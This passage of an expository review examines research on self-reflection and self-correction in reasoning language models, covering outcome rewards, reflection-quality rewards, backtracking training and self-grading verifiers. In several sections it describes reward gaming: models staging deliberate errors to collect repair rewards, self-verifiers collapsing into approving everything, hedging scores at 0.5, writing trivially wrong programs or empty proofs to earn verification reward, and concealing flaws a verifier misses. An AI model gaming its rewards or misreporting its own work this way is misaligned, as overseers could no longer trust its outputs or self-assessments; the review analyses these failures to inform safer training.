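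Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") by comparing a model's first complete solution with its later ones. They report that in cases where at least one of the two solutions compared was wrong, both were wrong 75% to 83% of the time. Their figures imply that later solutions corrected only 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions.

In the same data, later solutions turned a right answer wrong at least 1.8 times as often as they corrected a wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with the net gains that Kang and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that a model sometimes writes a bad alternative solution but still submits its first answer.

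Jiang and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B about errors in its reasoning. In the first solution, it properly corrected 67% of them. In later solutions, it properly corrected only about 5%, while 64% of its responses were "fake corrections", in which it edited the text but continued with the faulty reasoning.

### Removing the checks and imitating them

Two of these groups also tried removing checks. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once plausible answers had appeared. This cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, which is not negligible when all the reflection after the first answer adds only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Long and colleagues suppressed only rechecks that resembled earlier unnecessary ones, which saved up to 20.3% of tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. Many individual checks therefore seem unnecessary, but stopping all of them is riskier.

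Kang and colleagues then trained two models to imitate traces cut off after one to six candidate answers. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and corrections for only 0.3.

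The team concludes that reflective training data improves a model's first answer but does not teach self-correction. However, every trace had to end in the right answer, including those cut off after the first candidate answer. The traces therefore seem to have contained few wrong first answers, which gave the model little chance to learn to correct errors. The result shows what models learn from imitating checks that confirm an answer, but checks that correct one might have had a different effect.

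### What a useful reflection contains

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classified 277,534 reasoning steps from DeepSeek-R1 into seventeen categories. Four of these are kinds of reflection: checking the work so far, asking what would have happened otherwise, finding the cause of a success or failure, and adjusting the strategy. Simple checking was by far the most common. A model labelled most of the steps, and its labels agreed less well with those of human experts for the rare kinds of reflection.

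In one of the rarer traces, a refutation worked because DeepSeek-R1 identified which assumption had caused a contradiction. A geometry problem gave the area of a quadrilateral inside a triangle as 288, but the coordinates supplied with the diagram gave the whole triangle an area of 81. DeepSeek-R1 detected the contradiction and correctly inferred that the coordinates were only for drawing. It then dropped the assumption that they matched the problem and started again.

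The models rarely corrected errors when they checked a finished answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace after that answer and prompted the model to reflect more fully, using instructions and examples that covered the cause of the error, the alternatives and a new strategy. The models solved 43 of the 62.

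This suggests that the models could repair many of their errors. But every case began with a wrong answer, so the test doesn't measure how often the same prompt would lead models to change right answers to wrong ones. The models might also have solved some of the 62 if asked for a new solution without the special instructions. Newer models may check their work better, since Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2.

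### Why an outcome reward can keep useless checks

Under GRPO, a useless recheck gets the same advantage as the rest of the output it appears in. Suppose eight of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's sixteen outputs for a question are right and eight are wrong, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If six right outputs and four wrong ones contain a useless recheck, the rechecks have a total advantage of +2, and training makes them more likely. This happens even if the rechecks change no answers, as long as they appear more often in outputs that succeeded for other reasons, for example because the model tends to recheck after a solution has worked out neatly.

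Some researchers call the result vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that a species keeps after they lose their function. On this account, a pattern of text becomes common because it once accompanied success, and it remains after the model no longer needs it. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not penalize length, so a useless check did not lower the reward unless the output reached the token limit.

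The argument explains why useless checks survive, but it explains less well why they spread. If five right outputs and five wrong ones contain the recheck, their advantages cancel. The frequency of a pattern unrelated to success will drift up or down by chance, but it should not rise steadily. A large increase in "wait" therefore suggests that the word has some connection with success, though not necessarily a causal one.

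Another objection is that rewarding only the final answer may remove most unhelpful text, and that the clearest cases of useless reasoning come from unfamiliar tasks or from rewards that also depended on the reasoning. It is also hard to show that a check is useless, because one that confirms the result nineteen times may catch an error on the twentieth, and the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers.

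A length penalty would directly discourage useless checks, but it could also remove the rare useful ones or push the model to compress its reasoning until people can no longer follow it. Some later training methods instead reward a reflection for what it changes.

### The case that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the same mechanism can favour good reasoning. The verifier rewards a right answer even when the model reached it by flawed reasoning. But if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, it will earn more reward on average.

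Let s be the share of outputs with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that such an output has the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of outputs, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ.

With s = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these are +0.97 and −0.24. By the theorem, the first is positive and the second negative whenever α > β, so training makes sound reasoning more likely.

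The argument depends on α exceeding β, an assumption Wen and colleagues call the logic prior. This assumption can fail when pretraining has left a model with a bias that happens to produce right answers. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. The theorem also assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers, and it does not guarantee that the improvement carries over to new problems.

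Rewarding only the final answer is compatible with vestigial reasoning. If s is the share of outputs with a particular kind of check, the formula gives an advantage of zero when the check doesn't affect the answer. A sound solution followed by a pointless recheck will still score higher than a flawed solution. Corrective checks should be favoured too, if they appear often enough in the samples and raise the chance of success.

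### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning did not raise the chance of at least one right answer among several samples, a measure known as Pass@K for K samples. Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives credit for lucky guesses, which become more likely with many attempts at problems that have short answers. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. If G outputs include D that meet both conditions,

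CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K outputs from n. Suppose that four of ten outputs have the right answer but only one also has sound reasoning. Pass@5 is then 97.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. On ordinary Pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of samples grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every sample count. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

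An 8-billion-parameter model judged whether the reasoning was correct, so the result depends on how well that model finds errors. Other researchers have since audited this ability. The programming results avoid this problem because running the code against tests makes it much harder to succeed by guessing. A different model trained by reinforcement learning had a higher ordinary Pass@K than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench.

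After 400 training steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Once every output in a group has the right final answer, training on that question stops, so any errors or useless checks in the reasoning remain.

Wen and colleagues make a good case that outcome rewards can improve reasoning as a whole, but they do not measure whether the model corrects more of its own mistakes. A model that reasons soundly from the start would score as well on CoT-Pass@K as one that makes an error and corrects it.

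### Reflection before reinforcement learning

The logic prior is plausible partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model had already seen examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included a large amount of text containing reasoning traces, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models. The team says it did not add these answers deliberately. It credits pretraining with giving the model plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the best.

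Drawing on earlier research, Long and colleagues similarly say that pretrained models reflect only occasionally and seldom improve their solutions by doing so. They say reinforcement learning makes reflection more frequent and apparently more effective.

This weakens the claim that reflection first appeared during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, but reinforcement learning could still have taught the model when reflection helps. It could also have simply made the model write "wait" more often. To tell which, researchers could give the original and trained models the same unfinished solutions, some of them wrong, and compare how many errors each model fixes and how much correct work it spoils.

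## Rewarding reflections that repair an error

An outcome reward gives a correct final answer the same score whether the model's check repaired an error or changed nothing. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to reward useful reflection directly. They first trained models to imitate their own successful critiques, then used reinforcement learning in which another language model scored the quality of each reflection.

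### Self-Critique Fine-Tuning

In Self-Critique Fine-Tuning (SCFT), a model solves a mathematics problem and then critiques its own solution, correcting it if necessary. SCFT builds its training data by rejection sampling, which here means generating many critiques and keeping only those that end in the right answer. Each training example has the question and the solution as input and the critique as output, so the model practises responding to wrong solutions without practising writing them.

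The filter checks only the final answer, so a critique with a mistaken diagnosis can pass. In the paper's example, the areas of two triangles are in the ratio 4 to 5 and the smaller area is 20. The solution multiplies 20 by 4/5 and gets 16. The critique solves the problem again, correctly gets 25, and only then notes that the answers disagree. It attributes the error to taking the ratio to be 4/5, but the ratio was right and the mistake was multiplying by it instead of dividing.

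Kang and colleagues tested whether corrective examples help when a model imitates the whole trace, including the error. They found 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one trace that repaired a wrong answer and another that only confirmed right answers. From these they built five training sets, with repairs in 0% to 100% of the traces. Training on more repairs did not make the models better at turning a wrong answer into a right one. SCFT might work better because it leaves the error out of the text the model imitates, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

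Wang's team also varied the mix of critiques. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 critiques that corrected wrong solutions averaged 60.8% on four benchmarks. Adding 500 critiques that confirmed right solutions raised the average to 61.7%, and adding 3,000 lowered it to 60.2%. These differences are small. The scores measure how well the model solves new problems, so they do not show whether a model trained only on corrections would start rejecting right solutions, as the imitation-trained model in SymCE rejected true theorems.

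### The hierarchy of reflection rewards

The second stage is Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards (RLERR). A strong model such as GPT-4o reads each trace and judges its reflections by five principles, starting with the most basic:

1. Truthfulness: the reflection is right about whether the earlier step was correct.
2. Constructiveness: it proposes a correction or a specific next step.
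3. Specificity: it identifies exactly where the error is.
4. Substantiveness: it checks the work rigorously, for example by deriving a formula again.
5. Information gain: it breaks a repetitive loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

The judge combines these into a single score:

| Score | What the reflection does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Calls a correct step wrong, or confirms a wrong one |
| 3–5 | Repeats the same faulty logic, finds an error without fixing it, or stays vague |
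| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it |
| 9–10 | Verifies the answer by a different method, breaks a loop, or finds a major shortcut |

An untruthful reflection cannot score above 2, however long it is. The team then uses GRPO to train the model on these scores, with eight outputs per problem. The published objective contains only the judge's score, but the team says elsewhere that RLERR combines it with an outcome reward. The paper does not give the weights.

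### The Effective Reflection Ratio

To measure the result, Wang and colleagues define the Effective Reflection Ratio (ERR) over a set of responses:

ERR = (A₁R₁ + A₂R₂ + … + AₙRₙ) / (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ),

where Rᵢ is the number of reflections in response i, and Aᵢ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. They count reflections by counting keywords. Two short traces show what this measures:

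| Trace | Reflections | Correct? | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 92. Wait, 17 × 6 = 102. The answer is 102. | 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 17 × 6 = 102. Wait, let me check that. The answer is 102. | 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |

Both traces get a perfect score, although only one of them repairs an error. If a model repairs one mistake and then makes another that leads to a wrong answer, it gets no credit for the repair.

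The ERR measures accuracy but gives more weight to responses with more keywords. It would equal ordinary accuracy if right and wrong responses contained the same number of keywords on average. On the AIME 2024 competition, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, started with an accuracy of 40.2% and an ERR of 0.32, so its wrong responses must have contained about 1.4 times as many keywords on average as its right ones. After RLERR, its accuracy was 44.2% and its ERR 0.48, which means the ratio had fallen to about 0.9.

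The gain in accuracy alone would have raised the ERR only to about 0.36. The rest of the increase means that the model reflected more when it succeeded or less when it failed, perhaps because it got stuck in loops less often.

One of the paper's examples shows such a loop. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model finds the right answer, 211, then replaces it with 5 and defends the new answer, using 32,225 tokens. The trained model also reaches 211, flags it as possibly too large, checks a smaller case and keeps its answer, using 14,556 tokens. The paper presents this as evidence that the model has learned to correct its mistakes. The shorter trace is an improvement, but its check only confirms an answer that was already correct.

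### Results on AIME

The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 answers per problem, which the paper calls pass@1, with the ERR in brackets. Self-distillation is a control in which the model was trained on the same number of its own correct solutions.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, before | 40.2% (0.32) | 28.5% (0.17) |
| Self-distillation | 37.3% (0.43) | 29.8% (0.19) |
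| SCFT | 41.3% (0.40) | 28.3% (0.19) |
| SCFT and RLERR | 44.2% (0.48) | 31.0% (0.33) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | 55.6% (0.26) | 39.4% (0.14) |
| Self-distillation | 57.9% (0.25) | 40.2% (0.19) |
| SCFT | 60.2% (0.38) | 45.4% (0.21) |
| SCFT and RLERR | 63.1% (0.50) | 48.1% (0.33) |

SCFT helped the 7B model more than self-distillation did, but it made little difference to DeepScaleR. After self-distillation, DeepScaleR's ERR on AIME 2024 rose from 0.32 to 0.43 while its accuracy fell, so a higher ERR does not always mean higher accuracy.

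To separate the effects of the two rewards, the team trained DeepScaleR with the outcome reward alone, the reflection reward alone, and both together. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed around 42% to 44% with either reward alone, while the combination peaked near 49%. The team concludes that the rewards reinforce each other. However, the RLERR model scores only 44.2% on the same competition in the team's main results, about the same as with either reward alone. The 49% is the peak of a noisy training curve, so it exaggerates the gain. Reporting several full runs with the outcome reward alone would show how much the reflection reward adds.

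### Correcting another model's answers

The best evidence of repair comes from a small test in which the 7B model critiqued Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven answers were right and 23 wrong.

| Critic | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 of 23 | 2 of 7 | 20.0% |
| After SCFT | 4 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 33.3% |
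| After SCFT and RLERR | 9 of 23 | 1 of 7 | 50.0% |

The increase from one repair to nine is substantial. But the trained critic scored 63.1% when it solved the same problems itself, so it would probably have done better by ignoring the other model's answers. Before training, it scored 55.6% alone and 20.0% as a critic. Reading a wrong solution evidently made it more likely to give the wrong answer, and training reduced this effect but did not remove it.

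The errors in this test also came from another model, so the test cannot establish self-correction. In the SCoRe experiments, training by imitation made a model better at fixing another model's programs but not its own.

Wang and colleagues warn that their training could make a model overly cautious, so that it sometimes tries to "correct" valid steps. The test contains too few right answers to estimate this risk, since one spoiled answer out of seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 50%.

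### Whether the reward encourages staged errors

If repairing an error earns more than avoiding it, a model could learn to make errors that it can then repair. The progress bonus in SCoRe would create this incentive if the first attempt also received it. More generally, *Confident First, Reflective Second* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that when a model gives a first answer and then reviews it, the same review adds less the more accurate the first answers are. A reward for improvement therefore penalises good first answers.

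If the ERR were the reward, the easiest way to raise it would be to add keywords to correct responses, because an empty "wait" counts the same as a staged error followed by a repair. RLERR avoids this by using the judge's score as the reward and the ERR only for evaluation.

However, the judge's score does favour a repair over a plain recheck. Suppose four outputs all reach the right answer and receive these scores:

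| Output | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and verifies it by another method | 9 | +1.18 |
| Makes a deliberate slip and fixes it | 8 | +0.78 |
| Solves the problem and repeats the same calculation | 4 | −0.78 |
| Solves the problem without reflecting | 3 | −1.18 |

The two low scores are assumptions, since the rubric has no rule for scoring a plain recheck of correct work or a correct solution without reflection. Adding an outcome reward would not change these advantages, because all four answers are right and would receive the same bonus.

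The method partly discourages staging errors. Verifying an answer by another method scores higher than repairing an error and does not require one. A model that makes a deliberate error might also fail to repair it and lose its outcome reward. The truthfulness rule prevents the simpler strategy of calling a correct step wrong, but it does not penalise deliberate errors, because the model is right to call them errors. A model that cannot find a second method may therefore still get a higher reward by staging an error than by solving the problem without one.

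Repairs could become more common after RLERR only because errors did, in which case the model would not have improved. The team did not measure whether errors increased. A reasonable test would be to count wrong intermediate steps on the same problems before and after RLERR.

Other methods leave more or less room for staging:

- *M3-AD* (2026), on detecting industrial defects, gives a reflection a bonus only if it corrects a wrong first prediction and charges a cost if it leaves a right one unchanged. Taken alone, this part of the reward pays a model to fail first.
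- *SRPO* (2025) pays 0.5 for correcting a wrong solution and 0.25 for keeping a right one, and rewards the first solution separately for accuracy. Failing first pays only if that separate reward is worth less than 0.25.
- *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) rewards only the tokens of a reflection that leads to a successful retry, so the failed attempt earns nothing.

Lin and colleagues reward the first answer only for its own correctness. The reflection earns +1 for correcting a wrong answer and −1.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and they add other protections for the first answer. Compared with an outcome reward, this raised first-answer accuracy in video question answering by 4.1 points and final accuracy by 3.7 points, so the reflection itself contributed slightly less. This approach is harder to apply to RLERR, which scores a continuous trace where errors and repairs can occur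 anywhere.

### Learning from real dead ends

A search produces plenty of errors without any need to stage them. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small Qwen3 models on puzzles in which a program can check every move. The model can add a step, finish, or backtrack to an earlier step and give a reason. The training loop works as follows:

1. The model imitates correct solutions.
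2. It explores several continuations from a point near the end of each solution, and the program records which branches fail and why.
3. The model imitates the successful steps. For each failed branch, it learns to backtrack to the step where that branch began.
4. The process repeats from earlier starting points, so the model has to search further each time.

As in SCFT, wrong steps appear in the input, but the model does not learn to write them. After a backtrack, the program deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note about what went wrong. These notes noticeably raised the solve rate on Sudoku, probably because without them the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

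The team sorts backtracks into four classes. Suppose that steps 1 and 2 are right, steps 3 and 4 are wrong, and the model has just written step 4:

| Class | Backtracks to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Step 4 | This is the current step, so the model goes nowhere |
| Valid | Step 3 | This step is earlier but still wrong |
| Correct | Step 1 | This step is right, but going back to it discards step 2, which was also right |
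| Perfect | Step 2 | This is the last right step before the error |

The valid class also includes false alarms, where the model backtracks although none of its steps is wrong.

The main comparison is with models that imitated only correct solutions:

| Task | Before training | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 0.0% | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11% | 65% | 82% |
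| 4×4 Sudoku, expert | 0% | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 0.0% | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph is a maze in which the model sees only the moves available from its current position. Training on failed branches increased the number of backtracks per maze from 0.47 to 2.14 and the share of backtracks that were perfect from 23% to 48%. This is strong evidence that the model learned where to return. However, the maze reveals each dead end, so the model did not have to detect its errors on its own.

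In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The abstract reports a gain of 13 points, but the results show 21. Most of that gain did not involve backtracking. The model trained on failed branches solved about 690 tasks that the other model did not, or 25.2% of the 2,740 test tasks. It backtracked in only about 11% of those successes, or roughly 76 tasks, which is 3% of the test set.

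The extra training data also contained new successful branches, which may have improved the model's ordinary planning. Beresnev and colleagues do not report a model trained on those successes without the failures, which would separate this effect from the effect of training on failures.

A model can backtrack to the right place and still fail to continue correctly from there. On Sudoku, three training passes through the failed branches produced better backtracks than one pass but usually lowered the solve rate.

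### Recovering from a wrong start in medicine

No program can check each step of a medical diagnosis, so *Med-REFL* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) estimates the quality of a step from the final answers it leads to. A model builds a tree of possible reasoning paths for each exam question. A step's value is the number of paths through it that end in the right answer, minus the number that end in a wrong one, divided by the total. With six right paths and two wrong ones, the value is 0.5.

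This estimate can credit a wrong step for a later repair. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in other step-by-step training data. It uses a language model to find the paths that succeeded by correcting the step, and counts those paths as failures for that step. Med-REFL's formula has no such adjustment.

The team used the trees to build 33,000 pairs of texts for DPO, about 21,000 of them on reflection. In a reflection pair, the preferred text moves from an error to a branch that ends in the right answer, while the rejected text moves to another wrong step. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MedQA exam questions from 59.9% to 65.7%. Imitating only the preferred texts raised it to 60.3%, perhaps because imitation also reinforces the error before each repair.

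Yang's team then forced models to continue from a wrong first step on two sets of 500 questions. One set used errors from Llama's reasoning, and the other used misleading steps written by Gemini 3 Flash. Huatuo-o1, a medical reasoning model, recovered on 56.9% of the first set after training, up from 46.2%, and on 30.5% of the second, up from 25.9%. Training on the ordinary reasoning pairs alone slightly lowered both scores, so the gains seem to have come from the reflection pairs.

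In another test, the team told a model to rethink questions it had answered wrongly. After training, Huatuo-o1 changed 14.2% of these answers, up from 9.5%, and 21.5% of the changed answers were right, up from 12.7%. It therefore corrected about 3% of its errors, compared with 1.2% before. The questions have five options, so switching at random from a wrong answer would be right 25% of the time, but Yang and colleagues treat the results as evidence of genuine self-correction.

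## Models trained to grade their own work

Wang and colleagues needed a stronger model to score each reflection. A model that could reliably grade its own work would not need a stronger one, and it could determine when to revise an answer that nobody else had checked. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write and grade mathematical proofs. Models trained with simpler versions of this idea have often learned to approve whatever they write.

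### A verifier for proofs and a check on its objections

A proof in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with an answer key, and Lean cannot check it. Shao and colleagues therefore began by training a verifier. They collected 17,503 problems that require a proof, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

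The verifier lists the faults it finds and then gives a grade s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's grade, so the list of faults doesn't affect the reward. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by a number that could be zero. A verifier still earns the full reward if it gives the proof 0 for an algebra mistake that isn't there.

To fix this, the experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's scores were used both to reward the verifier and to measure this quality, so the real improvement may be smaller.

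Later evidence supports the need for a second check. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on proofs with experts' verdicts and reasons. The average share of flawed proofs that models rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons were also right. By this measure, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of flawed proofs.

### Why admitting a flaw can pay

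When Shao and colleagues asked the proof generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an analysis, with the reward

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and m is the quality of its analysis, from 0 to 1. If an accurate analysis gets m = 1, the rewards are as follows:

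| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (complete) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fundamentally flawed) | 1 | 0 |

The range in the fourth row depends on how the meta-verifier scores an analysis that overlooks the errors.

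The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and GRPO can learn from this difference even on problems the model cannot solve. If four sampled proofs are all fundamentally flawed and two of the outputs admit it, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If the reward scored only the proof, all four would get an advantage of zero. The model also has no incentive to make errors on purpose so that it can admit them, because a complete proof gets a reward of at least 0.76 and a flawed one gets at most 0.62.

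But the training rewards honesty only about flaws the verifier can find. If the verifier gives a 1 to a proof with a subtle gap, a generator that also gives itself a 1 gets the full reward, while one that points out the gap and grades itself 0.5 gets at most 0.88.

The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator, and that requires grades for new proofs. The team sampled many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier review the ones that reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade as its label. If no analysis found a real fault, the label was 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely.

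Repeated sampling helps with faults that the verifier sometimes catches. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a gap, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it. But if the verifier always misses a certain kind of fault, the process will label proofs with that fault complete and train the next verifier to make the same mistake.

### Results and who graded them

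DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested, on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. I give this comparison little weight because the team's own verifier did the grading, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy a verifier of this kind. In another experiment, repeated self-assessment and revision substantially improved proofs of problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, again as graded by this verifier.

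The competition results are more convincing, because mathematical experts graded them:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, while the best human competitor scored 90. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses.

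Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the generator typically identified the genuine faults in its other proofs. Self-correction requires this ability to tell sound proofs from faulty ones, although only four problems in the three competitions fell short of a full solution. They did not compare this generator with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so the proof reward and the search could account for much of the success.

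### How a model learns to approve everything

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from expert grades and stayed fixed while the generator trained against it. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without these safeguards. They trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist, a verifier answered yes or no for each item, and the reward depended on the share of items that passed.

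Dash and colleagues measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so a lenient verifier could not inflate the score. When the model being trained was also the verifier, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, even though the reward it gave itself went up. They call this always-yes collapse.

Suppose the instruction is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". With the simplest version of the reward, a careful verifier and a permissive one would score three responses like this:

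| Response | Careful verifier | Advantage | Permissive verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three requirements | 1 | +1.22 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the word "travel" | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One paragraph about Paris that uses "travel" | 0.33 | −1.22 | 1 | 0 |

The average reward rises from 0.67 to 1 although the responses are the same. With a separate verifier, the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier already scores higher. If the model and verifier share weights, the model can also raise its reward by grading more leniently, and nothing in the objective favours changing the responses over lenient grading. The model also tends to be most overconfident about the kind of response it writes most easily, which is the kind it has to judge.

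Once the verifier approves everything, all the advantages are zero. That would stop further progress but would not by itself push accuracy 19 points below the starting level. The damage probably came earlier, when the reward favoured bad responses that the verifier approved. It could also have come from the shared weights, since learning to approve responses changes the same weights that generate them.

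Another run supports the importance of shared weights. When the team used a frozen copy of the original model as the verifier, the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost unchanged from the start. The model's judgement was too poor to be useful, but that judgement did little harm when training could not change it.

A similar collapse can occur without a separate grading step. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studied models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority vote. Accuracy improves at first, then falls as the reward approaches its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. This happens only when training uses many problems, because the problems share the model's weights, so a small push towards one answer can spread among them. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse.

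### Labels, repeated votes and a penalty for yes

Dash and colleagues stabilised self-grading in three ways:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also trains as a verifier on items with known labels, and on its own recent responses when the votes are clear. With eight votes, at least six yes votes make a positive example and at most three make a negative one.
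- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on responses that failed at least one item.

The penalty is somewhat blunt. By the published rule, it applies to every item in a failed response that received a yes vote, including the items that the response really satisfied. If the Paris response fails only because it says "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct verdict that it has three bullet points. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better:

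| Version, after 100 training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

The remedy turned a loss into a gain of about three points. However, these runs lasted only 100 steps, and the naive run showed its full collapse only by step 400, so we do not know whether the gain would last. A separate verifier was much more effective. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the same model reached 82.4% after 200 steps. Because of the known labels, the model still depends on outside information about what counts as correct.

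*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes another safeguard, meant to keep the model from increasing its reward through shortcuts. Self-verification training starts only when the model's progress stalls and concentrates on hard cases, and its influence depends on the quality of the solutions. The report says this made training converge faster.

### Comparing two solutions at a time

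Part of the problem may be that a model grading one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which only 4 of a model's 16 solutions were correct. When the model graded them one at a time, it gave 12 solutions the top score of 10 and chose one that was too slow. When it compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one. On the CodeContests benchmark, pairwise comparison raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% without any training.

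The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them. The model scores both programs in a pair, and the team converts each score to a value v between 0 and 1. The correct value, y, is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The model receives a reward of 1 − |v − y| for each score, but only if v is within 0.2 of y. The reward for the comparison is the average of the two scores' rewards.

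Without the 0.2 threshold, the model learned to give every program a score near 0.5. If a program has a 50% chance of being correct, every score earns 0.5 on average, but a score of 0.5 earns that amount every time. Confident scores earn more only once the model can tell good programs from bad ones. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the model has to give scores closer to 0 or 1 to earn a reward.

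A second failure involved pairs in which both programs were wrong. The model began to write empty or trivially wrong programs because they were easy to recognise as failures, which earned it the verification reward. Singh and colleagues therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward contains a weak form of the same incentive, since a model can earn 0.24 by submitting an empty proof and honestly grading it 0. Suppose the model always recognises its complete proofs, recognises 70% of its failures, and makes fundamental errors whenever it fails. Giving up then earns more reward on average than a real attempt if the chance of a complete proof is below about 9%. Partial credit for proofs with minor errors reduces this incentive, and the team does not report that the model gave up in this way.

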